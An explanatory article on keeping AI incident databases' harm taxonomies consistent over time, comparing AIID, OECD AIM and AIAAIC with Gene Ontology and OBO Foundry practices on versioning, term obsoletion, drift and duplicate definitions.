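# Maintaining shared taxonomies of AI incidents and harms: lessons from biomedical ontologies

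## What are AI incident taxonomies and biomedical ontologies, and how do shared categories go wrong?

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Researchers, journalists and governments use these databases to learn what goes wrong with AI and how often. To make the records countable, editors sort them with a taxonomy, a set of defined categories usually arranged in a hierarchy. For example, "financial loss" and "physical injury" might both fall under "harm". Biologists and medical researchers sort their records with ontologies, which are machine-readable taxonomies that also set out how categories relate to one another, for example that a retina is part of an eye. Both taxonomies and ontologies need upkeep, and when it fails, the totals can mislead even though each record looks correct.

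### Three databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Its founders took inspiration from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the programme that gives each known software flaw a standard number. AIID editors distinguish reports, which are source documents such as news articles, court filings or regulators' notices, from incident records. An incident record is the editors' short account of one event, with a number, a title and a date, and it can have many reports attached. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later opened an inquiry, editors would add its notice to the existing record instead of creating a new one.

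AIID editors rely on public, mostly second-hand evidence such as press reports, legal allegations and company disclosures, and they often cannot find out basic facts about the system involved (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). When that paper was written, the database held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports. Editors also have to judge what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. AIID has an incident record for the whole affair, though one could argue that each family suffered a separate incident.

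The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. Using three articles per event, a model also writes a title and summary and assigns a type of harm, a severity and a country. To catch repeats, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM. It keeps adding articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that an article published later is likely to become a separate event, so AIM may count a story twice if it returns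 to the news, perhaps when a lawsuit begins.

The third database is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and has since become an open public resource, independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. People curate it by hand, and it includes controversies as well as incidents. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) write in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that it contains more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more reports.

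An annotation assigns an incident record to a category, such as financial loss. Users can then find every case of financial loss or count such cases by year. The databases differ in what they annotate. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), AIM labels harm, severity, stakeholders and geography; AIAAIC labels risk, harm, sector, system and governance; and AIID labels harms and offers further optional taxonomies. An event that appears in all three can therefore have three sets of labels.

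### The Gene Ontology and the OBO Foundry

The Gene Ontology (GO) is a shared, structured vocabulary for what genes do, and biologists have used it for more than two decades. Each of its categories, called terms, has a label, a definition and an identifier, which is a permanent code that stays the same when the label changes. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" (GO:0003700), which is roughly the job of proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Relations connect the terms. This one "is a" subtype of "transcription regulator activity", while other terms are "part of" something larger, as a step is part of a chemical pathway. In July 2025 GO had 39,906 terms, covering what a gene's product does, where in the cell it does it, and which wider biological process it contributes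 to.

A GO annotation links a gene's product, usually a protein, to a term, to record that it has the function the term describes. Every annotation is based on evidence, which may be a direct experiment or something less direct, such as an inference from a related gene. By July 2025 GO held 1,135,364 annotations with experimental support, from more than 185,000 scientific papers. An incident database is organized similarly, with incidents in place of proteins and news reports in place of scientific papers.

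Biologists often use GO for statistical analysis. For example, a biologist who finds 200 genes unusually active in a tumour can test which GO terms are attached to those genes more often than chance would predict. This is called enrichment analysis. The result depends on which genes carry which annotations, and therefore on how GO's editors have defined each term.

GO is one of many ontologies in the Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry, a group whose members develop their ontologies under common principles. Under the OBO Foundry's *Principles*, an ontology must have a permanent web identifier, a clearly specified scope and written definitions for most of its terms. Its developers must mark and store each version, and one person must be responsible for dealing with users and with the Foundry. Some of the principles are only recommendations, such as that developers "should"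 announce major changes before a release. A term must always refer to the same things in the world, so if a new definition would substantially change what the term refers to, the developers must create a new term with a new identifier.

### Drift

That rule addresses drift, which is a change in what a category covers in practice while its name stays the same. If a category drifts, its yearly figures measure different things, even though a graph plots them as one series. Drift has three sources, which an invented database can illustrate.

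Editors may rewrite the definition. Suppose the database defines "physical harm" as injury or death, and that each year there are 20 incidents with an injury and another 15 with a narrow escape. In January 2025 the editors widen the definition to include narrow escapes but leave the older records as they are. The count rises by 75 per cent, from 20 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, even though the number of incidents with an injury hasn't changed.

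Annotators may also change how they apply a category while its definition stays the same. Suppose volunteers choose one main harm for each incident in 2024, and the paid staff who replace them in 2025 tick every harm that applies. The volunteers would record a leak of customer data that ended in fraud only as "fraud", while the staff would also record it as "loss of privacy". If there are 40 leaks a year and privacy is the main harm in 25 of them, the privacy count rises from 25 to 40 without any edit to the taxonomy.

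Real databases go through changes of this kind. Before November 2024, AIM used older machine-learning techniques instead of language models, and the OECD's *Event Registry data* still describes that method. The OECD has since been re-annotating the older records with the newer method to keep the series consistent. This is the right response, but the two halves of the series are not strictly comparable until the work is complete. Human annotators also vary, so a change of staff may be enough to change a count. Paeth and colleagues report that when a team applied a taxonomy of harms to AIID incidents, repeated work on definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

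AIID's current tagging rules could have a similar effect. Editors should now tag each new incident with the specific system involved and a reusable class such as "AI coding assistants", where the evidence supports it. An editor who opens an old record for another reason does not have to research missing tags. This saves a lot of labour, and Atherton and McGregor provide for planned audits of older records. Until then, a chart of coding-assistant incidents by year is likely to slope upwards partly because recent records have fuller tags.

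The last source of drift is the technology, which can change while a category's definition stays the same. Suppose the invented database has a category called "chatbot error", defined as a conversational program giving a user a wrong answer. In 2019 it holds 10 incidents, all involving scripted customer-service bots that got an opening time or a refund rule wrong. In 2026 it holds 60. Five involve scripted bots, and the other 55 involve people asking a general-purpose language model about their medicines or their legal rights. Every annotation is correct, but the chart shows one problem growing sixfold, although the old problem has halved and a more serious one has appeared under the same name. Product names can mislead in the same way, and Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026.

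Some of these changes are harder to detect than others. An edited definition is easy to find if the editors kept the old wording. A change in annotators' habits doesn't show up in the taxonomy, but current annotators can reveal it by relabeling a sample of old records and comparing the results with the original labels. That test would miss a change in technology, because the old and new labels would agree on every record. Someone who knows the subject has to notice that the category now contains two different kinds of event.

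Drift adds to other weaknesses in incident counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They favour trends over absolute numbers, partly because a constant bias distorts a trend less. If a database misses nine in ten incidents every year, a doubling still looks like a doubling. But drift is a bias that changes over time, so looking at trends doesn't protect against it, and many readers want trends from these databases. For instance, the OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's media reports into 14 themes and separates those with a growing share of coverage from those with an intermittent or declining one.

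### Fragmentation

Fragmentation is the growth of separate taxonomies that classify the same things in different words, with no record of how the words correspond. Taxonomies that classify different things, such as one for the causes of incidents and another for the harms, can coexist without this problem.

Suppose one database files voice-cloning scams under "fraud" and another files them under "impersonation". The first has 30 cases and the second has 25, so a researcher who wants a total for AI-assisted deception reports 55. But 20 of the scams are in both databases, so the true number is 35. The overlap is hard to spot because the researcher can't tell from the labels that a "fraud" record and an "impersonation" record may describe the same scam.

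Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had to deal with this problem when they pooled AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They grouped records with similar text and nearby dates, then had a language model judge which ones described the same incident. After merging, they had 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from AIM. They told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate whereas a wrong merge deletes an incident. Some double counting therefore probably remains. They reused the databases' descriptions of incidents but reclassified every incident under a single scheme. They told the model to treat the databases' own fields as information to check, and to ignore those fields when identifying the organisations involved, because the databases define "developer" and "deployer" differently.

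*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on the same three databases but counts each entry in each database as a separate observation. Its 9,705 observations comprise 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, so an event can appear up to three times. This does little harm in a study that aims to classify how organisations respond to incidents, but the total should not be read as the number of separate events.

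The number of taxonomies keeps growing. Abercrombie and colleagues listed 14 existing ones that deal with AI risks and harms, and complained that such schemes use inconsistent names and definitions and that nobody maintains them. AIAAIC's existing categories had become hard to manage, in part because generative AI and emotion recognition had brought harms that the categories did not cover, so Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a new taxonomy.

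### Keeping up with the technology, or comparing over time

AIAAIC's situation is an example of a general problem that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) presents as unsolved. Categories have to stay meaningful as AI changes, but continually revising them breaks comparison over time. The paper's example is a taxonomy that sorts incidents by AI method and was designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. If left unchanged, it would now put most incidents under "other". Its counts would still be comparable from year to year, but readers would learn almost nothing from them about what is happening. If the editors replace the categories, the new counts become informative but can't be compared with the old ones.

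Re-annotating every old record after each revision would give both, but the labour required grows with the database. Less laborious methods involve some loss, and the practical question is how much is lost and whether users can see it.

Biomedical ontologies are a useful comparison because they face the same conflict and have had longer to work on it. Biological knowledge changes, many separate groups annotate the records, and researchers run statistics on the annotated records. Between November 2022 and July 2025, GO's editors added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173, about a tenth of the total. Aleksander and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can alter the results of an enrichment analysis, and they ask anyone who publishes one to cite the GO release used. The project keeps its releases in a public archive. Atherton and McGregor similarly ask researchers who count AIID incidents by tag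 to record the date on which they took the data, because merging or renaming tags can change the totals even when no new incident has occurred.

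## How can a category be changed without corrupting the records that use it?

The OBO Foundry requires its members to keep each ontology release available and unchanged, because researchers who cite a release depend on it. It also has rules about when an edit is big enough to need a new term, how to withdraw an old term, and how much warning to give users. These rules are meant to let developers keep revising an ontology without changing the meaning of records annotated years ago.

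### Fixed releases

Under the OBO Foundry's *Principle: Versioning* (Principle 4), developers publish an ontology as a series of official releases, each with a version identifier. The identifier is either a date, such as 2009-11-06 for a release of the Ontology for Biomedical Investigations, or a number, such as 187 for a release of ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals. The Foundry prefers dates. Each release also gets its own permanent web address, separate from the one that always leads to the latest release. The version identifier must appear both in the release's address and inside the file. If the files move, the developers must redirect the address.

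Developers may not change an official release, even to correct a misspelt word. They put the correction in a new release, and users decide when to switch. If developers edited the published file instead, two researchers could cite the same release but have used different definitions. Developers can edit working copies as often as they like.

Fixed releases let a user of old data look up what a category meant when someone applied it. In the earlier example of "physical harm", a researcher can compare the releases from before and after the change, see that the editors widened the definition, and apply the old definition to the 2025 records to get a comparable count.

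A date in a file's address can also help readers find the right release when the text gives the wrong date. Aleksander and colleagues compare two releases of GO and give the older one's date as 3 November 2025, but the address beside it contains 2022-11-03.

An archive preserves old definitions but doesn't connect them to records, so a database must also note which release was current when an annotator chose each category. If an identifier's meaning changes between releases, anyone who pools several years of records must check every term against every release. A rule that each identifier keeps the same meaning would make those checks unnecessary.

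### When an edit requires a new term

In June 2025 the OBO Foundry announced that it had approved Principle 19, a rule to limit what it calls semantic drift. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) had already listed "concept permanence" among the requirements for a medical vocabulary, along with identifiers that carry no meaning of their own. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a training guide to the clinical terminology SNOMED CT, still follows Cimino's list heading by heading.

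Principle 19 requires developers to create a new term when a new definition would substantially change what the existing term refers to. The OBO Foundry's *Principle: Stability of Term Meaning* requires them to apply the same test to changes in the formal logical statements attached to a term, because these also help fix its meaning.

Annotators attach records to identifiers, not to labels. Robert Stevens and Duncan Hull illustrate this with the term "head" in *Separating Concepts from Labels* (Ontogenesis, 2010). Developers can change the label to the German "Kopf" without changing what any annotation means. But if they change the definition and keep the identifier, every old annotation changes meaning without anyone rechecking the records. Identifiers are therefore usually meaningless strings of digits, and developers never reassign them.

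Labels can change freely, even for social reasons. Doctors now use "granulomatosis with polyangiitis" for a disease once named after Friedrich Wegener, whose Nazi past came to light. The disease is the same, so it needs no new identifier. *Merging and obsoleting*, part of the editors' manual for the Mondo disease ontology, uses this example to show how to mark an old name as a "historic and discouraged" synonym.

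Ontology developers may make minor edits to a definition for clarity, grammar or punctuation. They decide case by case what counts as minor, but must consider users' feedback. Suppose that "physical harm" means "an AI system injures or kills a person". Changing the wording to "kills or injures" is minor. Adding near misses, or harm to animals, requires a new term. Adding "including psychiatric injury" is harder to classify. If annotators have always counted psychiatric injuries, the edit only makes their practice explicit, but if they have left them out, it widens the category. Developers could check by applying both wordings to a sample of old records and seeing whether any record changes category.

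Discovering new cases does not require a new term. The Foundry's example is "phosphoprotein", a protein in which at least one amino acid carries a phosphate group. If a study finds 2,000 more of these proteins, the term has more known members but the same meaning.

That reasoning is sound for proteins, but it leaves a gap when the technology changes. The invented category "chatbot error" kept the same definition while its contents shifted from scripted bots to language models, so Principle 19 does not require the category's editors to act. They could still withdraw it as "too vague", one of the Foundry's grounds for considering withdrawal, but only if someone noticed the problem. Principle 19 therefore prevents drift caused by rewritten definitions but does little about drift caused by new technology or annotators' habits.

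The Foundry also cannot easily enforce the central test. Its automatic checks for Principle 19 cover the format of withdrawn terms, such as whether the label has the right prefix. None compares a term's old and new definitions to see whether the meaning has changed. Catching such changes depends on developers' judgement and users' complaints.

### Withdrawing a term

Creating a new term often means withdrawing the old one. Developers do this by obsoletion, which takes the term out of use but keeps its identifier and definition on record. The Foundry requires four steps:

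1. Flag the term as obsolete in a field that software can read.
2. Put the word "obsolete" and a space in front of the label, in lower case and with no added punctuation.
3. Remove the term's logical links to other terms.
4. Remove or replace every use of the term elsewhere in the ontology. If A is part of B, B is part of C, and B becomes obsolete, the developers state directly that A is part of C.

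The flag marks the term as obsolete for software, and the prefix does the same for human readers. Removing the links stops programs from treating the term as a current part of the hierarchy, but it can also hide records from searches. For example, if "voice-cloning scam" is a subtype of "fraud" and the link between them is removed, a search for all types of fraud will miss any record that still carries only the obsolete term. Somebody therefore has to move those records to another term. Aleksander and colleagues report that when GO's editors plan to withdraw a term, curators review its annotations by hand and choose another term wherever they can.

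When developers withdraw a term, they should add a pointer to what users should use instead. A "replaced by" pointer gives an exact replacement, while a "consider" pointer gives one or more terms that might fit. *Keep terms up-to-date*, from the Cell Ontology, an ontology of cell types, has an example of each. The developers withdrew "osteoprogenitor cell" and named a single replacement, and they tell users that a program can safely move annotations to it. They also withdrew "cell by function", because any cell can be classified by its function and the term therefore meant no more than "cell". They listed three possible replacements ("cell", "native cell" and "cell in vitro") and told users to pick the appropriate one, which only a person who knows what the original experiment involved can do.

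SNOMED CT has a similar pair of links. According to SNOMED International's *Concept Inactivation*, a withdrawn concept can have at most one "replaced by" target, and editors use "possibly replaced by" when there are two or more candidates. If a concept was ambiguous from the start, *Ambiguous Concept* requires editors to identify every meaning it could have had and link the concept to at least two possible equivalents.

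Biomedical practice isn't entirely consistent on this point. Mondo's editors never give a term both kinds of pointer. But the standard definition of the reason code "term split", as reproduced in the online ontology collection AgroPortal, tells developers to list all the new terms under "replaced by". A program that treats every "replaced by" pointer as safe to follow would then find more than one destination and have no way to choose between them. Any incident database that borrows these pointers should reserve "replaced by" for a single safe destination.

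Developers may also record why they withdrew a term. Mondo uses codes to mark terms that fall outside its scope, that editors have split or merged, or that belong in another ontology. GO attaches comments, such as one explaining that "ribosomal chaperone activity" described a class of gene products and a biological process instead of a molecular function. The reason helps users judge their old records. Annotations that used a term before it was split were probably right but coarse, while those that used a term for something that turned out not to exist were wrong.

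When Mondo's editors want to bring back a withdrawn term, they prefer to create a new term with a new identifier and add a "replaced by" pointer from the old one. GO's editors, however, have a procedure for restoring the original term.

The retained definition is useful only if people can find it. In April 2026 the OBO Foundry (2026) reported a stricter rule requiring each term's permanent web address to lead to a page about that term. Someone who finds an unfamiliar identifier in an old spreadsheet should then be able to look it up directly.

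### Warning users

Under the OBO Foundry's Principle 13, *Notification of Changes*, developers should announce major changes, such as planned obsoletions and large rearrangements of the hierarchy, at least seven days before the release that contains them. A release note published with the release doesn't count, because it gives users no chance to object or prepare their data.

Mondo's editors normally leave at least two months for comments before they obsolete a term, and they check whether certain outside databases use it. They can move sooner if the term does not describe a disease. Gene Ontology's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term* contains a template for the warning email, with blanks for the reason, the number of experimental annotations affected, and a deadline. If nobody objects by the deadline, the editors take that as agreement. Some ontologies put the warning in the file itself,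 where it reaches people who download the ontology but don't follow its mailing list. OBO Academy's *Obsoleting an Existing Ontology Term* mentions a tag, "scheduled for obsoletion on or after", that developers can attach to a term while it is still in use.

### Why the Gene Ontology stopped merging terms

The Gene Ontology's editors used to merge many duplicate terms, using the procedure in *Merging Ontology Terms*. They chose a "winning term", preferably the one with the better label, definition or place in the hierarchy. They made the other term's identifier an alternative identifier for the winning term, and its label a synonym. They could use parts of the other term's definition to improve the winning term's, but the other term no longer had its own entry.

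Merging terms loses information that obsoletion keeps. In 2022, for example, GO's editors merged "cellular protein metabolic process" into "protein metabolic process". A user who looks up the narrower term's identifier in a later release finds the broader term, and that entry doesn't show what the narrower one covered. For this reason, *Looking up obsoleted entities*, part of the manual for the ontology software toolkit OAK, calls merging "more extreme" than obsoletion with a replacement.

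A curator working on an ontology for WormBase, a database about a laboratory roundworm, found that some obsolete terms disappeared when software converted the ontology from one file format to another (chris-grove, 2019, *ODK dropping some terms when generating OBO file*). The curator was told that the software was working as intended and had kept only the terms' identifiers because "terms merged" was given as the reason for withdrawing them. WormBase wanted its users to see the old label, the old definition and the replacement, so the curator's team deleted the stated reason, which made the software treat the terms as ordinary obsolete ones.

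In October 2022, GO's editors discussed whether to merge terms or make them obsolete. One member preferred obsoletion with "replaced by" because merging "seems to confuse users", according to the minutes in Gene Ontology's *Ontology meeting 2022-10-24* (2022). About a week later, GO's annotators were asked whether they objected to the proposal and whether their tools could handle it, according to Gene Ontology's *Annotation Conf. Call 2022-11-01* (2022). Aleksander and colleagues confirm that GO has not merged terms since 2022 but do not explain why. The case against merging therefore rests on what it deletes and on a few curators' experience, rather than on a study of how often users made mistakes. Strong evidence isn't needed, because obsoletion with a replacement serves the same purpose and keeps the old entry.

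### A worked example: splitting "synthetic media misuse"

Suppose an incident database has a category H14, labelled "synthetic media misuse". Its definition is "someone uses AI-generated images, audio or video of a real person to cause harm", and it is a subtype of H3, "malicious use". Annotators applied it to 100 incidents in 2025. The editors now want to separate impersonation fraud, in which someone poses as a real person to obtain money, from non-consensual sexual imagery, because the two problems call for different responses.

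If the editors reread the 100 records, they would find that 45 describe only impersonation fraud, 35 describe only sexual imagery, 5 describe both, and 12 describe something else, such as a fake video of a politician. The press reports for the other 3 give too little detail to tell. Suppose also that exactly the same mix of incidents occurs in 2026.

The quick method is to edit the category in place. On 1 January 2026 the editors rename H14 "impersonation fraud", rewrite its definition to match, and create H27 for non-consensual sexual imagery. They leave the old records under H14. All 100 of those records now appear as impersonation fraud, although no annotator made that judgement and 35 of them have nothing to do with it.

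Following the biomedical rules, the editors would instead leave the meaning of H14 alone. They would create two new categories, H27 for non-consensual sexual imagery and H28 for impersonation fraud, and announce the change in advance. Mondo's *SOP Splitting Terms* has its editors reserve the new identifiers at the start, notify users, and wait for two release cycles before making the split. In the new release, the entry for H14 would look like this:

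| Field | Entry for H14 after obsoletion |
|---|---|
| Label | obsolete synthetic media misuse |
| Definition | OBSOLETE. Someone uses AI-generated images, audio or video of a real person to cause harm. |
| Status | Obsolete |
| Link to H3, "malicious use" | Removed |
| Reason | Term split |
| Consider | H27 (non-consensual sexual imagery); H28 (impersonation fraud) |
| Comment | Use both if both apply. If neither applies, or the reports are unclear, use H3. |

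Each old record still carries H14 until someone reviews it. That annotation is out of date, but it is true. Five records show how the two methods differ:

| Incident in 2025 | Category shown after the edit in place | Category after obsoletion and review |
|---|---|---|
| A caller clones a manager's voice and persuades an employee to send money | Impersonation fraud | Impersonation fraud |
| Pupils circulate fake nude pictures of a classmate | Impersonation fraud (wrong) | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
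| A scammer uses a fake sexual video of a performer to pose as her and sell subscriptions | Impersonation fraud (incomplete) | Both new categories |
| A fake video shows a candidate pulling out of an election | Impersonation fraud (wrong) | Malicious use |
| A newspaper reports that police are investigating a "deepfake" of a teacher, with no details | Impersonation fraud (unsupported) | Malicious use |

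The yearly counts differ too. In 2026 annotators apply the new definitions to new incidents, so they record 50 cases of impersonation fraud and 40 of sexual imagery, counting the 5 mixed cases in both categories.

| Method | Impersonation fraud, 2025 and 2026 | Non-consensual sexual imagery, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit in place | 100, then 50 | 0, then 40 |
| Obsoletion, before anyone reviews the old records | No figure, then 50 | No figure, then 40 |
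| Obsoletion, after review | 50, then 50 | 40, then 40 |

After the edit in place, a reader would wrongly conclude that fraud had halved and a new kind of abuse had appeared. Obsoletion without a review leaves a gap in the chart, but a reader can see it and ask about it. Only the review produces a correct series. The rules on obsoletion make that review possible, but people still have to carry it out.

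Someone has to do the review by going back to the reports about each incident, because the identifier H14 doesn't show which new category a record belongs in. A program that followed the pointers and always chose H28 would label all 100 records as fraud, which is the same error that editing the category in place produces.

Suppose the editors also discover that H19, "voice-cloning scam", and H22, "AI voice fraud", have definitions that cover exactly the same events. They withdraw H19 and add the pointer "replaced by H22". A program can then change every H19 to H22 without anyone rereading the records, because any record that fits the old definition must also fit the new one.

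Moving records to a broader category passes the same test. Every case of synthetic media misuse is a case of malicious use, so a program could move all 100 records from H14 up to H3 without creating a false statement. The records would lose detail, although the editors could still do the finer review later if the database kept each record's earlier identifier. Some biomedical projects accept this kind of compromise. SNOMED International allows the target of "replaced by" to be more general than the withdrawn concept. GO's editors went a little further. The minutes of Gene Ontology's *Ontology meeting 2023-05-08* (2023) record their decision to create a pointer called "annotations can be replaced by", which lets a program move annotations to a chosen term whose meaning isn't exactly the same as the old one's. The editors hoped it would make reviews easier.

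### Harms that depend on social norms

Principle 19 suits proteins better than it suits some harms. Whether a protein carries a phosphate group doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but whether an incident belongs under "loss of privacy" or "loss of dignity" depends partly on what people at the time consider acceptable. For example, a database might define a privacy harm as "an AI system intrudes on someone's life in a way that a reasonable person would object to". Face recognition at a supermarket door might meet that definition in 2020 but not in 2035, because shoppers have got used to it. The category would then cover different events even though its definition hadn't changed.

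If such a category never referred to a fixed set of things, editors can't determine whether an edit would change that set. They might create a new identifier each time attitudes shift, which would split the data into many short series. Or they might call every revision minor, and the rule would then fail to protect existing records.

The OBO Foundry requires a term's referent to stay the same "within reason". Only substantial changes require a new term, and editors can withdraw a term that has become too vague or too widely misused. This makes the rule more flexible, but editors of a contested category must still judge which changes are substantial.

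An operational definition is more helpful because it defines a category by something an annotator can check, such as "an AI system disclosed a person's medical, financial or location data to someone whom that person had not authorised to see it". Attitudes to privacy could change a great deal without altering which incidents fit. But the category becomes narrower than the harm people care about, and may no longer include face recognition at supermarket entrances. Editors could instead count only incidents in which a court or regulator found a breach of privacy law. But laws differ between countries and change over time, and a rise in the count might only mean that regulators had become more active.

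Editors can also list examples that fall inside and outside a category. For "impersonation fraud", they might include a call that uses a cloned voice to request a bank transfer and exclude an obvious parody of a politician. The list guides annotators and gives editors a practical version of the Foundry's test. They apply any proposed wording to the listed cases, and if a case moves into or out of the category, the edit isn't minor. Annotators may still disagree, as they did at the AI Incident Database, and no list will cover every case that a new technology produces.

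A medical classification can remain usable while experts disagree about its categories. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association stopped treating Asperger's disorder as a separate diagnosis and included it in autism spectrum disorder. People disputed the decision, but a researcher who knows its date and both sets of criteria can account for the change. Mondo's editors also have to decide what counts as a disease. They exclude resistance to the drug colchicine because they consider it a trait, and they have restored some withdrawn disease groupings because a published classification used them. Identifiers and obsoletion records let users see what the editors decided and when, though they don't settle such disputes.

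The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor can often examine a patient again under new criteria, but an incident record may rest on two or three news articles that leave out the facts a new definition requires. Diagnoses also tend to involve symptoms that persist when opinions change, whereas the category for a harm such as offence or loss of dignity is largely about people's reactions.

For categories of that kind, editors could record the event separately from the judgement. For example, they would use a stable term to record that a shop scanned customers' faces without asking them, and add a dated judgement that annotators in 2026 considered this a loss of privacy. Principle 19 works well for the event description. Later annotators could add their own judgements without overwriting the earlier one. Each record would take more work, and there still wouldn't be a single long-run count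 of privacy harms, because people in different years would have counted different things.

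## Does it work to define each term in only one place?

A stable identifier keeps one ontology consistent over time, but it doesn't stop another group from defining the same thing under a different identifier. Biologists did this so often that the number of ontologies became an obstacle to combining data. Smith, Ashburner and colleagues (2007) set out to solve this problem in *The OBO Foundry*. Part of the Foundry's solution is orthogonality, the rule that only one ontology defines each term and all others borrow it from there. Studies since 2009 show that developers borrow terms but also keep creating duplicates. The rule has worked best where ontologies cover clearly different subjects.

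### What the rule requires

Each definition should belong to one ontology, though a whole team can write and revise it. Under the OBO Foundry's Principle 5, each ontology must keep to its declared scope. If its developers need a term from outside that scope, they should import it from the ontology that covers the subject.

Principle 11 of the OBO Foundry requires each ontology to name one person as its contact, who mediates discussions about changes and makes sure that feedback gets an answer. A mailing list or help desk doesn't qualify, because everyone on a list can assume that someone else will reply. The contact may delegate the work, and should find a successor before leaving.

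Developers borrow a term by using its original identifier. *The Non-Coding RNA Ontology (NCRO)* lists many examples, including "gene" from the Sequence Ontology (SO:0000704) and "translation" from GO (GO:0006412). Because the identifiers are the same everywhere, software can match records from different ontologies without comparing labels. Developers can also use a cross-reference, a looser method in which they create their own term and note the identifier of the corresponding term in another ontology.

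An ontology that borrows a definition holds a copy, which can go out of date. The risk grows if developers take the term from another ontology that had itself borrowed it. In September 2025, a member of the OBO Foundry's governing committee warned that this practice easily produces several versions of one term, according to the committee's minutes (*OBO Operations Meeting PUBLIC Rolling Agenda (2024-)*). Guidelines the OBO Foundry finalised by April 2026 recommend importing a term from the ontology that maintains it.

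### When the owner lacks the term

When a term is missing from the ontology where it belongs, developers who need it can ask that ontology's team to add it. The Disease Ontology's developers, for example, supplied disease terms that the Protein Ontology's team had requested. Developers can also do the work themselves. The Plant Ontology's curators write definitions of plant processes for GO, then use the resulting GO terms in their own ontology. The OBO Foundry cites both as examples of Principle 10, which commits its members to collaborate.

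As an exception, Principle 5 lets developers define a term themselves when no suitable ontology exists and the need is immediate. They should put the term in a separate module that others can reuse and a future ontology can build on.

That exception doesn't cover an owner who exists but is slow or unwilling to add terms. Ontologies usually take the names of organisms from NCBI Taxonomy, but it lacks many of the cultivated plant varieties that the developers of FoodOn, a food ontology, need. They use Wikidata identifiers instead, and find it easy to add entries there. Another committee member had a long list of genetically modified mice that NCBI would not add. In September 2025 the committee considered recommending Wikidata for such cases but left it out of the guidelines, and the question was still open in April 2026.

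The committee has been more permissive about the NCI Thesaurus, a large cancer vocabulary. In August 2025 two members said they make their own versions of its terms, sometimes with modified definitions, and link them to the originals as close matches. The committee discussed a proposal to allow this when the original is poorly defined or poorly placed in the hierarchy. So developers already make exceptions to single ownership when they don't accept the owner's definition.

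Owners can also disagree about who should define what. In Principle 10, the OBO Foundry encourages developers in the same field to divide the subject between them or merge their ontologies, with mediation if they can't agree. Reviewers also raise the issue with developers of new ontologies. In June 2025 the OBO Foundry reported that reviewers had told the developers of the Exercise Medicine Ontology to import terms for diseases and clinical measurements from existing ontologies, and to document future requests to those ontologies. The committee accepted the ontology later that month.

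Committee members argued for longer about relations, such as "part of", which have their own ontology, the Relation Ontology. They disagreed about when a specialised relation could stay in the ontology that needed it. An April 2025 proposal would have allowed this only if that ontology also defined the kinds of things the relation connects. A member objected that one ontology already contained many relations that would fail this test, and that getting a relation into the Relation Ontology takes effort.

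The OBO Foundry (2025) published a compromise rule in October. Developers must reuse an existing relation where they can. They may keep a new one in their own ontology, but must place it under a broader relation from the Relation Ontology if a suitable one exists. Users of the shared ontology can then understand the local relation at least in general terms. An incident database could likewise place its own category for a specialised harm under a shared parent.

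### Borrowing and duplication in 2009 and 2010

In *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?*, Ghazvinian, Noy and Musen (2011) made the first quantitative check of the rule. They examined 53 ontologies that were candidates for Foundry membership, at three dates six months apart. Their software converted each term's preferred label to lower case, removed spaces and punctuation, and looked for identical labels in different ontologies.

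They then sorted the matching pairs into reuse and overlap. A pair counted as reuse if both terms had the same identifier, if one cross-referenced the other, or if developers had clearly tried to use another ontology's identifier but had written it incorrectly. All other pairs counted as overlap, meaning that two ontologies had independently defined terms with the same label.

| | September 2009 | March 2010 | September 2010 |
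|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in the 53 ontologies | 272,168 | 311,351 | 318,872 |
| Reuse | 10,972 (4.0%) | 13,358 (4.3%) | 17,067 (5.4%) |
| Overlap | 9,598 (3.5%) | 9,566 (3.1%) | 9,992 (3.1%) |

Reuse of terms between ontologies rose by more than half in a year, but overlap didn't fall. In September 2010, 51 of the 53 ontologies (96%) had a term that overlapped with another ontology, while only 16 (30%) reused any terms. Four ontologies accounted for about four-fifths of the reuse, including one for zebrafish anatomy that took 96% of its terms from other ontologies.

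Between March and September 2010, developers reduced the number of pairs of ontologies with heavy overlap. But over the same months, three ontologies began to overlap with the Basic Formal Ontology, a set of 39 very general terms designed for other ontologies to reuse, because they had defined their own equivalents. Ghazvinian and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence the Foundry would reach orthogonality, meaning that each term is defined in only one ontology.

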